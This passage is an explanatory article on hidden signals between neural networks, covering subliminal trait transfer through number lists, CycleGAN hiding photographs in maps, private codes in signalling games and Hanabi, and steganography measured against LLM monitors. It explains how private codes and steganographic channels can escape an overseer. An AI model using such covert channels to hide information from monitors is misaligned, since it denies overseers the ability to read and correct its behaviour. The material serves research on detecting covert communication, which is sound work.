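# Hidden codes in neural networks: earlier reports of covert signalling and the transfer of traits through unrelated data

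## Codes, hidden signals and distillation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, not on rules written by a programmer. One network's output, such as an image, a string of symbols or a page of text, often becomes another network's input. These outputs can carry information that people looking at them do not notice. Researchers have reported examples since at least 2016, and the best-known recent one, from 2025, is called subliminal learning.

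Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained two networks together, one to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the other to turn the maps back into photographs. The maps look plain, yet the second network restores details such as the black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looks solid grey. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 that a trait can pass between language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, through unrelated data. Researchers instruct a model to love owls, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, discard any output that contains anything else, and train a second model on the rest. The second model then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (LoRA is a way of retraining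 a model with fewer resources), obtained this transfer with owls, cats, eagles and wolves, but not with dolphins.

In both cases, something passes through an output that looks innocent to people. But the map-making network trained alongside a partner, and the training rewarded the pair for recovering the photograph intact. The model that wrote the number lists had no such partner or reward. How much this difference matters to the comparison depends on how networks learn and on what counts as a code.

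### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the activations from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to get its own activation: a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b). The last layer's values are the network's output. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations vary with the input. A signal can therefore change the activations during a single run without lasting effect on the network, or it can serve as training data and change the weights.

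Training needs a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones as a single number. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight in the opposite direction: new weight = old weight − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, is a small number. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example z = 3x + 1 and L = z², where the chain rule makes the gradient 2z × 3 = 6z. If x is the adjustable number and starts at 1, then z is 4, the loss is 16 and the gradient is 24. One step with η = 0.01 takes x to 0.76 and the loss to about 10.8. Backpropagation applies the chain rule in this way to a whole network, working back from the loss to each weight.

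This procedure doesn't account for human perception unless someone builds it into the loss. If a pattern that people can't see lowers the loss as much as a visible one, the loss doesn't steer gradient descent towards the visible one. This is roughly how a photograph can end up hidden inside a map.

Fine-tuning means further training of a network that has already had its main training. The base model is the network, with its particular weights, from which the new model starts. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

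W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B is a tall thin matrix with r columns, A is a short wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. The rank r is far smaller than either dimension of W₀. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. By default B starts at zero (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026), so the model is identical to the base model when fine-tuning begins. A low rank also restricts the directions in which the weights can move, and Nief and colleagues argue that the transfer of animal preferences depends on that restriction.

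### Teachers and students

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, and credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version. Their setting was classification. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities:

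qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a picture of a BMW yields logits of 10 for "BMW", 3 for "garbage truck" and −2 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006. At T = 5 they are about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. A hard label records only "BMW". The full set of probabilities, called a soft label or soft target, also records that the teacher treats a BMW as more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature so that these small differences among wrong answers would influence the student. A person who reads only the teacher's top answer misses this information.

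There are two common ways to distil a language model, whose classes are the possible next tokens. According to *StatLLaMA* (2026), the student can match the teacher's probabilities at every token, which requires access to the teacher's logits, or it can train on the teacher's finished text. Finished text gives less information, since it shows only the chosen token at each position and not the whole distribution, but it is easier to get. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that recent industrial models rely mainly on such data.

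The teacher does not need special training, since a prompt is enough. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a student trained on a prompted teacher's outputs can absorb the effect of the prompt into its own parameters. Usually the outputs show that effect openly. For example, a teacher told to be brief writes briefly, and the student learns to do the same. Training on the number lists is also distillation, but nobody reading the lists would guess that they had anything to do with owls.

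### Codes, conventions and private codes

A code, such as Morse, is a mapping from states or contents to signals that some receiver can invert. A rule that turned every letter into the same dot would not be a code, because nobody could recover the letters.

A code is a convention when sender and receiver each follow it because the other does, and another code would have worked as well. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed conventions as arbitrary, self-perpetuating solutions to recurring coordination problems. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) is driving on the right, which each driver has reason to do because the others do. Lewis modelled communication as a signalling game. *Convention for One* (2026) describes the simplest form, which has two states, two signals and two acts. The sender sees the state, the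 receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both score 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. Using signal a for state 1 and b for state 2 works perfectly, and so does the reverse. The mercury in a thermometer is a code for temperature but not a convention, since mercury expands with heat whatever anyone does.

Lewis's full definition requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of the regularity, knows that everyone knows of it, and so on. Networks cannot sensibly be said to meet this condition, and some philosophers, including Ken Binmore, reject it even for people. Two other parts of the definition do apply to networks. The sender and receiver must fit each other, and a different fit must have been available that would have worked as well. The second part is a matter of degree, because some solutions are much more likely to emerge than others.

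Networks can develop conventions without being taught them. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes a version of the signalling game in which a sender network receives an object and emits a string of symbols, and a receiver network has to pick that object out from several distractors. Both networks get a reward when the receiver picks correctly. The symbols mean nothing at the start and gain a use only through repeated trials.

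Two sender-receiver pairs that train separately may settle on different codes. Such a code can be private, meaning that only partners with a shared training history, or copies of one model, can read it. If symbol 7 means red in one pair and blue in another, a receiver from the second pair will misread a sender from the first. Researchers can check for this with a cross-pairing test, which pairs a sender with a receiver from a separate training run. English is a convention but not a private code, since strangers who learned it in different places can talk to each other.

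The mention of copies may look odd, since a convention seems to need two parties, but *Convention for One* argues that a person can have a convention with herself. In its example, a woman who wakes in the night tips over her medicine bottle to tell herself later that she has taken her pill. The philosopher Andrei Marmor had objected that a person knows her own past actions and so has no coordination problem with herself. The paper replies that the woman can rely on the bottle more than on her memory. Two runs of one language model are in a similar or worse position if neither has access to the other's input.

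Private codes are easy to confuse with private channels. Two people speaking plain English in an empty room have a private channel, since no one else can hear them, but anyone who came in could follow the conversation. If they spoke an invented language on a crowded bus, they would have a private code, which others could hear but not understand. Animals may also use private channels. *Wild chimpanzees’ use of single and combined vocal and gestural signals* predicts that chimpanzees will gesture rather than call when eavesdropping would be harmful, because a gesture reaches only those in sight. An overseer can defeat a private channel by watching it, but this does not work against a private code.

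### Hidden, covert, steganographic

A hidden signal is information in an output that a human reader or filter does not notice, whether or not it was hidden on purpose. For example, a digital photograph's file may record when the picture was taken. Someone looking at the picture will not see this, though nobody meant to hide it. Private codes and hidden signals can each occur without the other. Gibberish on a screen may be a private code, but it is hardly hidden, since anyone can tell that something odd is there.

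Covert signalling is sending a hidden signal where hiding it from a third party is rewarded or intended. The term is also used outside computing. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) describes a covert signal as one that its intended audience receives accurately but that stays obscure to others, such as a political "dog whistle" that has one meaning for the public and another for insiders. In the paper's mathematical model, covert signals reach fewer people than overt ones, so they do better only when enough receivers are neutral towards someone who has given no signal, being disliked is harmful enough, and senders are not too free to choose their partners. Where people can pick partners from a large pool, being open may serve them better.

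Intention is the difficult part of the definition. *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* requires the sender of any signal to intend, on some level, to send it, but intention is hard to establish even in people. In the experiment in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, participants chose a larger proportion of covert tweets as the number of political opponents in their audience rose, yet the researchers still could not tell what the participants intended. With a network, researchers can at least inspect the loss function. If hiding lowered the loss, then training rewarded hiding, and researchers can establish this without deciding whether a network has intentions.

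Steganography hides the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking content, whereas encryption hides only its meaning. A censor can see that a letter in cipher contains a secret, but may miss a word spelled out by the first letters of the sentences in a love letter. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) trace the scientific study of the subject to Gustavus Simmons's 1983 "prisoners' problem" in *On The Limits of Steganography*. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through the warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects any encryption. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, turns this problem into a formal game. The warden may sample ordinary traffic as often as he likes, and then receives either more ordinary traffic or traffic containing hidden messages. The scheme is secure if no warden with realistic computing power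 can distinguish the two with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

Anderson and Petitcolas add that such systems make sense only where there is an opponent. Many hidden signals have no opponent. The time stamp in the photograph, for example, is hidden but isn't steganography, because there is no warden to get past.

### Four questions

The labels overlap, and researchers do not all use them the same way. So for any reported case, it helps to ask what information is carried, who can read it, what training pressure produced it, and whether anything rewarded hiding it.

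Information can be specific content, such as the position of dots on a roof, or a disposition, such as a liking for owls. The two opening cases differ in this respect. The second image network recovers the photograph from its activations in a single run. The student model's preference changes because gradient steps on the numbers change its weights, and the model does not decode the numbers in that sense.

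Readability depends on the reader. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure how much a message improves a given reader's performance on some task. They compare a receiver who knows the code with a "sentinel", an agent of similar ability who does not, and call the difference the steganographic gap:

gap = (receiver's gain from the message) − (sentinel's gain from the message)

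If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent and the sentinel's from 50 to 55, the gap is 25 percentage points. The gap can be measured even when the message looks normal, as long as the receiver's use of it affects the receiver's behaviour. However, Anwar and colleagues count any message with a positive gap as steganographic, so a code invented by two networks that trained together would qualify even if no one had tried to conceal it. The gap is a good measure of who can read a signal, but it doesn't explain why outsiders can't.

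The image translator put the photograph's details into the map because its training loss penalized every difference between the original photograph and the one rebuilt from the map. The teacher model that wrote numbers had no comparable penalty. Its preference for owls came from a prompt, and no loss tied its numbers to what a student would later learn from them.

A network can be under pressure to carry information without being under pressure to hide it. In the image case there was some pressure to do both, because two other networks scored the translators' images on whether they looked real, and a map with a photograph visibly printed across it would have scored badly. In the owl case the researchers filtered the lists but did not use the filter's results to train the teacher, so training did not reward the teacher for getting past the filter. If they had trained the teacher on those results,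 it would have been under pressure to hide information.

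## Private codes between networks trained together

Two networks can develop a private code just by training together on a task where one has information the other lacks and the reward depends on their joint success. This can happen without an eavesdropper or any instruction to invent a code. David Lewis's signalling game is the simplest such task, and with three states it is small enough to work through completely.

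### Six codes that work equally well

In a three-state version of the game, the state is red, green or blue, each equally likely, the signals are a, b and c, and the receiver has to name the colour. The players win or lose together, as in the two-state version. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) gives this as a defining feature of Lewis's game.

A perfect code gives each colour its own signal. Red can take any of the three signals, green either of the remaining two, and blue the last one. That makes 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes. Each scores 100 per cent, so the reward doesn't favour any of them.

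In the neural version, accidents early in training decide between the six. Let p(m|s) be the probability that the sender emits signal m in state s, and q(s|m) the probability that the receiver names state s after signal m. The expected score is

J = ⅓ Σₛ Σₘ p(m|s) q(s|m)

J rises with p(m|s) at the rate q(s|m)/3, and with q(s|m) at the rate p(m|s)/3. The pressure on the sender to use b for red therefore depends on how often the receiver already answers b with "red", and vice versa, and this mutual dependence makes the code a convention. If every probability were exactly one third, no pairing would have an advantage, but the random starting weights make some pairings slightly more likely than others. A pairing that is more likely in both networks earns more reward, which makes it more likely still.

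The sender from one trained pair can be combined with the receiver from another. If training produces the six codes equally often, the two codes are identical one time in six, and the new pair scores 100 per cent. Three times in six they agree on one colour and swap the other two, for a score of one third. Twice in six they disagree on every colour and score 0. The average is (1 + 3 × ⅓ + 2 × 0)/6 = ⅓, the same as random guessing. With n states and n signals, there are n! perfect codes, and pairs combined this way average 1/n. For ten states, that means 3,628,800 codes and a 10 per cent success rate.

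The example also shows why a cross-pairing test needs many pairs. A researcher who tested only one new pair might happen to choose two networks with the same code and wrongly conclude that the code was public.

The signalling game dominates research on how networks develop codes. In a brief search for *ELCC*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) counted 43 papers that use minor variations of it. When two networks train only with each other, each adapts to the quirks of its partner, which they compare to a model overfitting the quirks of its training data. Drawing partners at random from a population reduces this somewhat. A single network can also use one code when it sends and another when it receives. *Emergent Language*, a 2024 survey, notes that in this case there is no common language, only separate codes for particular combinations.

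### Partners and strangers at Hanabi

Real tasks are less symmetrical than the three-colour game, so agents that have not played together before might do better than chance. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used the card game Hanabi to measure how much two agents' scores drop when they are first paired.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. They can spend a turn and a scarce token on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. A hint always has a literal meaning, such as "these two cards are blue", but experienced partners can use a convention that adds a second meaning, such as "play the newest one".

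Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by self-play, where the same agent plays both sides, using four network designs with three random seeds each. An agent scored an average of 23.97 points with its training partner, but 2.52 with the other eleven agents. Players kept their points when a game ended early, so the drop does not come from counting lost games as zero.

The gap comes from symmetry. Swapping two colours throughout the deck doesn't change how Hanabi works, and there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel the five colours. A convention that gives one colour a special use therefore has many equally good variants, just like the signals a, b and c. A self-play agent can pick any of them, because its partner always picks the same one. In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner treated the hint as an instruction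 to play the second card.

A smaller game shows how to avoid the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Players trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score the full point in training, but when paired with a stranger trained the same way, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can both pick out without a prior agreement.

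Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes agents train as if their partner might have broken the symmetries differently. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Other-play maximises

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling in every training game. A convention about one particular colour then fails in training, just as it would with a stranger.

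| Training method (Hu and colleagues) | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost the same when agents play with their training partners, so a pair's success together is very little evidence of whether its code is private. The added task of predicting whether a card is playable helps because it ties the agents' choices to facts about the cards rather than to habits they happen to share.

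The score of 2.52 is specific to that test, in which the separately trained agents differed in network design as well as random seed. A published self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues chose because it played comparatively well with others, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. How private a code becomes depends heavily on how the agents train.

Other-play also needs a game in which some features are not interchangeable. In the three-colour game every signal is interchangeable, so random relabelling holds the score at one third whatever the two networks do. In Hanabi, the order of the ranks gives strangers some common ground, but a few private conventions survived. Among the agents trained with other-play and no added task, the worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", a rule that relabelling the colours doesn't disturb. Treutlein, Dennis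 and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved more generally that several incompatible policies can all be best by other-play's standard, and that the method has no consistent way to choose between them. Training a population of agents, which reduces overfitting in signalling games, did not produce good play with strangers in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments.

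Hu and colleagues also tested agents with unfamiliar human partners. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with the published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The sample is small, but when Hu and colleagues compared games with the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in 3.

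### When a code resembles a language

An outsider can work out a private code piece by piece by watching it in use, if the code has regular parts, such as words for colours and shapes. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied when training produces such codes in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*.

Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering network sees an object, and a questioning network that cannot see it has to report two of its attributes, say colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and gets one back. Both networks then receive a reward of 1 if the report is right and −10 if it is wrong. The researchers trained the networks on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

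With 64 symbols available to each side, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a red filled triangle. This codebook had no entries for objects absent from training. The two networks got every training object right but reported both attributes correctly in only 25.6 per cent of cases with new objects.

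Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The first question symbol indicated which two attributes mattered, and the two answers jointly identified one of the 16 possible combinations. Unlike words in human language, the answer symbols had no stable meaning, because their use changed with the task and the round. Accuracy on new objects rose to 38.5 per cent.

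Only a third design produced recognisable words. It left the answerer four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so the answerer could no longer change a symbol's meaning from one round to the next. When asked about the shape and colour of a red filled square, the answerer would receive Y and reply 2, for square, then receive X and reply 4, for red. Accuracy on new objects reached 74.4 per cent, but the test included only about 13 of them, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the three designs.

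All three codes earned nearly perfect rewards in training, so the restrictions, rather than the reward, explain why only one resembles a language. Even the third code is arbitrary, because its question symbols could be assigned to attributes in 3! ways and its answers to the values of each attribute in 4! ways, which gives 6 × 24³ = 82,944 versions that would work equally well. A stranger would still fail at first, but would have only 15 meanings to learn instead of an entry for every object.

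### Success on random noise

A code can also differ from language by relying on features that people wouldn't use. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained a sender and receiver on pairs of photographs. The sender saw both pictures, knew which was the target and sent one symbol, and the receiver had to pick the target. Denamganaï and Walker report that Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols captured general properties of the objects, not low-level visual details.

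Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game and examined the two agents' internal representations. They used photographs of 463 kinds of object, which a separate, already trained image classifier converted into lists of numbers. The agents learned to communicate in 96 of 100 runs, each from a random starting point. For each agent, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar its representations of any two pictures were, then compared these similarities with the other agent's and with those in the classifier's numbers. The correlation was 0.98 between the two agents, but only 0.33 between either agent and the classifier. The similarity between two photographs of avocados was 0.82 in the classifier's numbers and −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

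Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, without retraining the agents. The agents still succeeded 95 per cent of the time. If the symbols stood for objects such as beavers, success should have dropped to about 50 per cent, the chance level, because noise depicts nothing. In over 99 per cent of noise pairs, the sender's most likely symbol changed when the researchers made the other item the target. These results suggest that the symbols meant something like "the one with more of this feature" rather than naming what was in the picture.

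*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) calls the result unsurprising, because networks can solve such games with hash codes, which are short labels computed from raw details of the input. This is especially easy in the two-picture game, where the receiver only needs enough information to choose between two options. The researchers instead had the receiver find the target among 128 images, and looked for conditions that would push the code towards visible content.

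The evidence is more mixed for a harder version, which Lazaridou and colleagues designed to stop agents from relying on details of a particular picture. In this version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. Agents trained this way still reached 87 per cent on noise, which Bouchacourt and Baroni take as evidence that they had not learned concepts. But the agents also reached 83 per cent on different photographs, where details peculiar to one photograph could not have helped. They must have used something that pictures of the same kind of object tend to share, though it may not be anything a person would recognise as the concept.

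The code in the noise result would be harder for a person to read than one that only assigns a, b and c arbitrarily. A person could learn that a means red after a few examples. To learn the noise code, they would also have to find the feature that the symbol stands for, which may not be visible.

### The negotiators that drifted from English

The best-known private code developed from English in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues tried to build chatbots that could bargain with people. Two players had to split a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each player, but neither knew how the other valued each item. After negotiating, each player separately stated the agreed division, and both scored 0 if their statements conflicted. The players therefore competed over the items but shared an interest in understanding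 the deal.

The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to a high score. The network practised against a copy of the imitation model, whose weights the researchers kept fixed because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". After every four reinforcement updates, they gave the network one update on human dialogue.

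The drift has the same cause as in the signalling game. The score depended on the deal, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* reprinted a remark by Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers: "There was no reward to sticking to English language". A fixed partner that had learned only from English speakers would probably misread odd wording, which would lower the score. If the partner's weights also change, it can adapt to the odd wording and the penalty disappears.

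With the safeguards in place, the drift was slight. On real human messages, Lewis and colleagues measured a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step) of 5.47 for the imitation model and 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Few of the people who bargained with the finished agents seemed to realise they were talking to machines.

The famous transcripts come from runs in which the bots' language had drifted. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces one from The Atlantic of 20 June 2017. One bot keeps repeating "to me" after a statement about balls, while the other repeats "i" before "everything else". A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, explains the repeated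 "i" as a count, so three of them claim three items. This is possible, but occasional deals are weak evidence for it. The linguist who wrote the Language Log post compared the output to what Google Translate produces from nonsense, and thought it probably wasn't like a new kind of human language. The repetition could be a code, a partly broken language model stuck in a loop, or some of both.

Facebook itself had written in its 14 June announcement that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating", and gave this as a reason for keeping the second model fixed. The fact-checking site Snopes traces how coverage of the announcement grew more sensational over the summer. By 31 July several outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected examples the next day, including an Australian broadcaster's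 "artificial intelligence emergency".

The story was partly true, since the researchers did stop those chats. The Independent quoted Mike Lewis's reason: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". They changed the training and continued. According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), Batra objected that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI. The reports also blurred the difference between a private code and a hidden one. The training did not reward concealment, unlike experiments that train networks to keep messages secret from an eavesdropper. When similar headlines appeared in 2026 about language-model agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, Kahn pointed out that those models had finished training, so they could not have drifted into a code in this way.

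### Whether the receiver uses the message

To settle what the negotiators' repetitions were doing, a researcher would have to show whether one bot's words changed what the other did. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages correlate with what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. They found that most measures then in use tested only for positive signalling.

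In some tasks, success alone shows that the receiver uses the signal. The receiver in the three-colour game has no other source of information about the colour, so it can score reliably above one third only by using the signal. The same is true of the noise experiment, where the receiver had no other way to know the target. Success in negotiation doesn't show this, because two agents might agree on a habitual division without using anything from the conversation.

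Lowe and colleagues built a case where the two conditions come apart. Two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged symbols and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed randomly every round, so it was hard to predict what the other agent would do. The researchers measured how much an agent's message m revealed about its own next action a, using mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

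This measure is 0 if message and action are unrelated. It would be 0.69 if an agent chose two actions equally often and its message always revealed which one. In the smallest game, with two actions and four symbols, the agents averaged 0.202. One of them clearly signalled its next move, and an observer could naturally have concluded that they were communicating.

The researchers then repeated the training with every message replaced by a random symbol before it arrived. The figure was 0.198, practically unchanged. They also took trained agents and calculated how the receiver's choice would change with each possible message if everything else in the round stayed the same, a measure they call the causal influence of communication. It was within 2 per cent of the value that indicates no influence in 89.3 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

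The receivers had little use for the messages because they could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table. The correlation came from the design of the networks, in which each agent computed its action and its message from the same internal layers. Training made those layers produce different activations in situations calling for different actions, so the message varied along with the action. The measure was still 0.171 when the researchers left the message output untrained, with random weights, but it fell to 0.028 when they gave messages a separate network.

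An intervention is therefore better evidence than a correlation, but switching the channel off can mislead, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar blank input even if the messages it used to get were worthless. Averaging over rounds can also mislead, by hiding real communication. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always makes the best reply, which depends on that round's payoffs. Over many rounds, the receiver will answer any given message with each of its two actions half the time, so message and reply are uncorrelated even though the receiver relies on the message every time. Measuring causal influence avoids this by comparing replies to different messages within a single round.

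Researchers disagree about when a network counts as listening to another. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) follows Lowe and colleagues in treating high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) considers positive listening a weak requirement and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* uses a looser definition that includes a receiver that processes a message and then disregards it, a case that a test of behaviour alone would miss.

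The symbols from the untrained message output carried information about the agent's next action, although no reward had shaped them and no receiver needed them. In the owl experiment, the teacher's number lists could likewise carry traces of its preference without any pressure to include them. But that alone would not explain why a student trained on the lists acquires the preference.

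## Information hidden in ordinary-looking output

An image can carry a signal that nobody notices, because it is made of many thousands of numbers and people don't see small changes to them. A symbol in a signalling game, by contrast, is recognisable as a signal even to someone who cannot read it. The networks that Chu and colleagues trained on aerial photographs and street maps hid signals in images this way, although nobody had asked for a secret channel.

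### Two demands that conflict

The networks use a design called CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched examples. Chu and colleagues used about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph Gy. There is no correct map to compare Fx with during training, so the loss relies on two indirect requirements.

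One training objective is to make the output look real. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish real maps from those F generates, and F's loss falls when the discriminator classifies a generated map as real. A fourth network does the same for G's photographs. However, F could meet this objective by generating a realistic map of a different place.

The other demand, the cycle loss, ties each map to its photograph:

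||GFx − x|| + ||FGy − y||

The double bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. The first term is zero only if G restores the photograph exactly from F's map. The standard settings, which *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses, multiply the cycle loss by 10 before adding it to the realism loss.

An example shows why these requirements conflict. Suppose we have four photographs, of a plain roof, a dotted roof, an empty field and a field with a tree, and only two real maps, a grey block and a green one. Both roofs should become the grey block, but then G gets the same input for both and cannot restore both photographs. To bring the cycle loss to zero, F has to produce four different maps, so at least two of them must differ from every real map.

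Aerial photographs and maps have the same problem on a larger scale. Chu and colleagues point out that a single map fits a vast number of photographs, which may differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. F cannot meet both requirements exactly, but it can come close if its maps differ from real ones in ways that G detects and the discriminator doesn't.

### Noise, compression and two trees

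Hidden detail like the black dots on the white roof returned in nearly every photograph Chu and colleagues tried, and also when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of image. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked flat. A real map processed the same way lacked this pattern.

They then added random noise z to the map and measured how much G's reconstruction changed:

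V = average of ||G(Fx + z) − GFx||

Over 50 photographs, V was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is too weak for people to see. Noise that varied more gradually across the image had little effect, which suggests that most of the information about the photograph lay in fine differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the visible map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

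In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, and made a second version with the tree in a different place. Each edit changed F's map slightly. They called these changes Δ′ and Δ″, and added both to the original map. G's reconstruction then contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts. This is what would happen if G were approximately linear for such small changes:

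G(Fx + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ GFx + dG·Δ′ + dG·Δ″

where dG is the rate at which G's output changes with its input. The hidden signal is therefore fairly orderly, at least within one map. But Δ′ was not a portable sign for "tree". When the researchers added it to an entirely different image, a tree did not always appear, and sometimes there were artefacts instead.

G's sensitivity to faint changes also links the result to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network produce a chosen output. Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map, then used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels until ||Gy − x\*|| was small. The altered map y looked the same as before, but G turned it into the target photograph. This worked with almost any starting map.

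The cycle loss has almost the same form as this attack. The main difference is that training adjusts F's weights instead of the pixels of one map, so F learns to produce such maps for any photograph. Training also adjusts G. The alteration needed for a successful attack shrank as training went on, so G's output was becoming easier to control with small changes to the map. F and G were adapting to each other in the same way that networks do when they develop private codes. But Chu and colleagues did not run a cross-pairing test, so their results don't show whether a G from another training run could have reconstructed the photographs from F's maps.

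### How much an invisible change can hold

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 196,608 values in all. Suppose each value may go down by one level, stay the same or go up by one. Three options carry log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the image has room for at most

196,608 × 1.585 ≈ 312,000 bits

or about 39 kilobytes. The original image takes up 197 kilobytes without compression, so the hidden store is about a fifth of that size. Many photographs of these dimensions would fit in it as ordinary JPEG files.

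This is an upper limit because it assumes that the reader knows what each value was before the shift and that nothing disturbs the image on the way. The original values are easier to work out on a flat grey roof than on a busy texture. If noise moves every value by about three levels, a shift of one level in a single value is unreadable, and a code would have to spread each bit over many pixels.

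Chu and colleagues did not measure how many bits their networks hid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case as a shortcut around the intended task, describes the hidden signal as a "full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph. With shifts of only one level, the blueprint would have to be compressed. Networks can hide whole pictures if trained to do so. *Style as Cover* (2026) credits Shumeet Baluja with a system that embeds a full-colour image in another of the same resolution.

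### Why training finds the hidden store

The CycleGAN result suggests an argument that could apply to other networks:

- The loss demands that an output carry certain information.
- The visible format of the output has no place for it.
- A second network can learn to read faint patterns.
- So training finds a hidden store.

Since 2017, several groups have tried to suppress the effect, usually because it spoils the images for practical use. Their experiments also test the argument, although few of the groups intended this.

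#### Relaxing the demand for information

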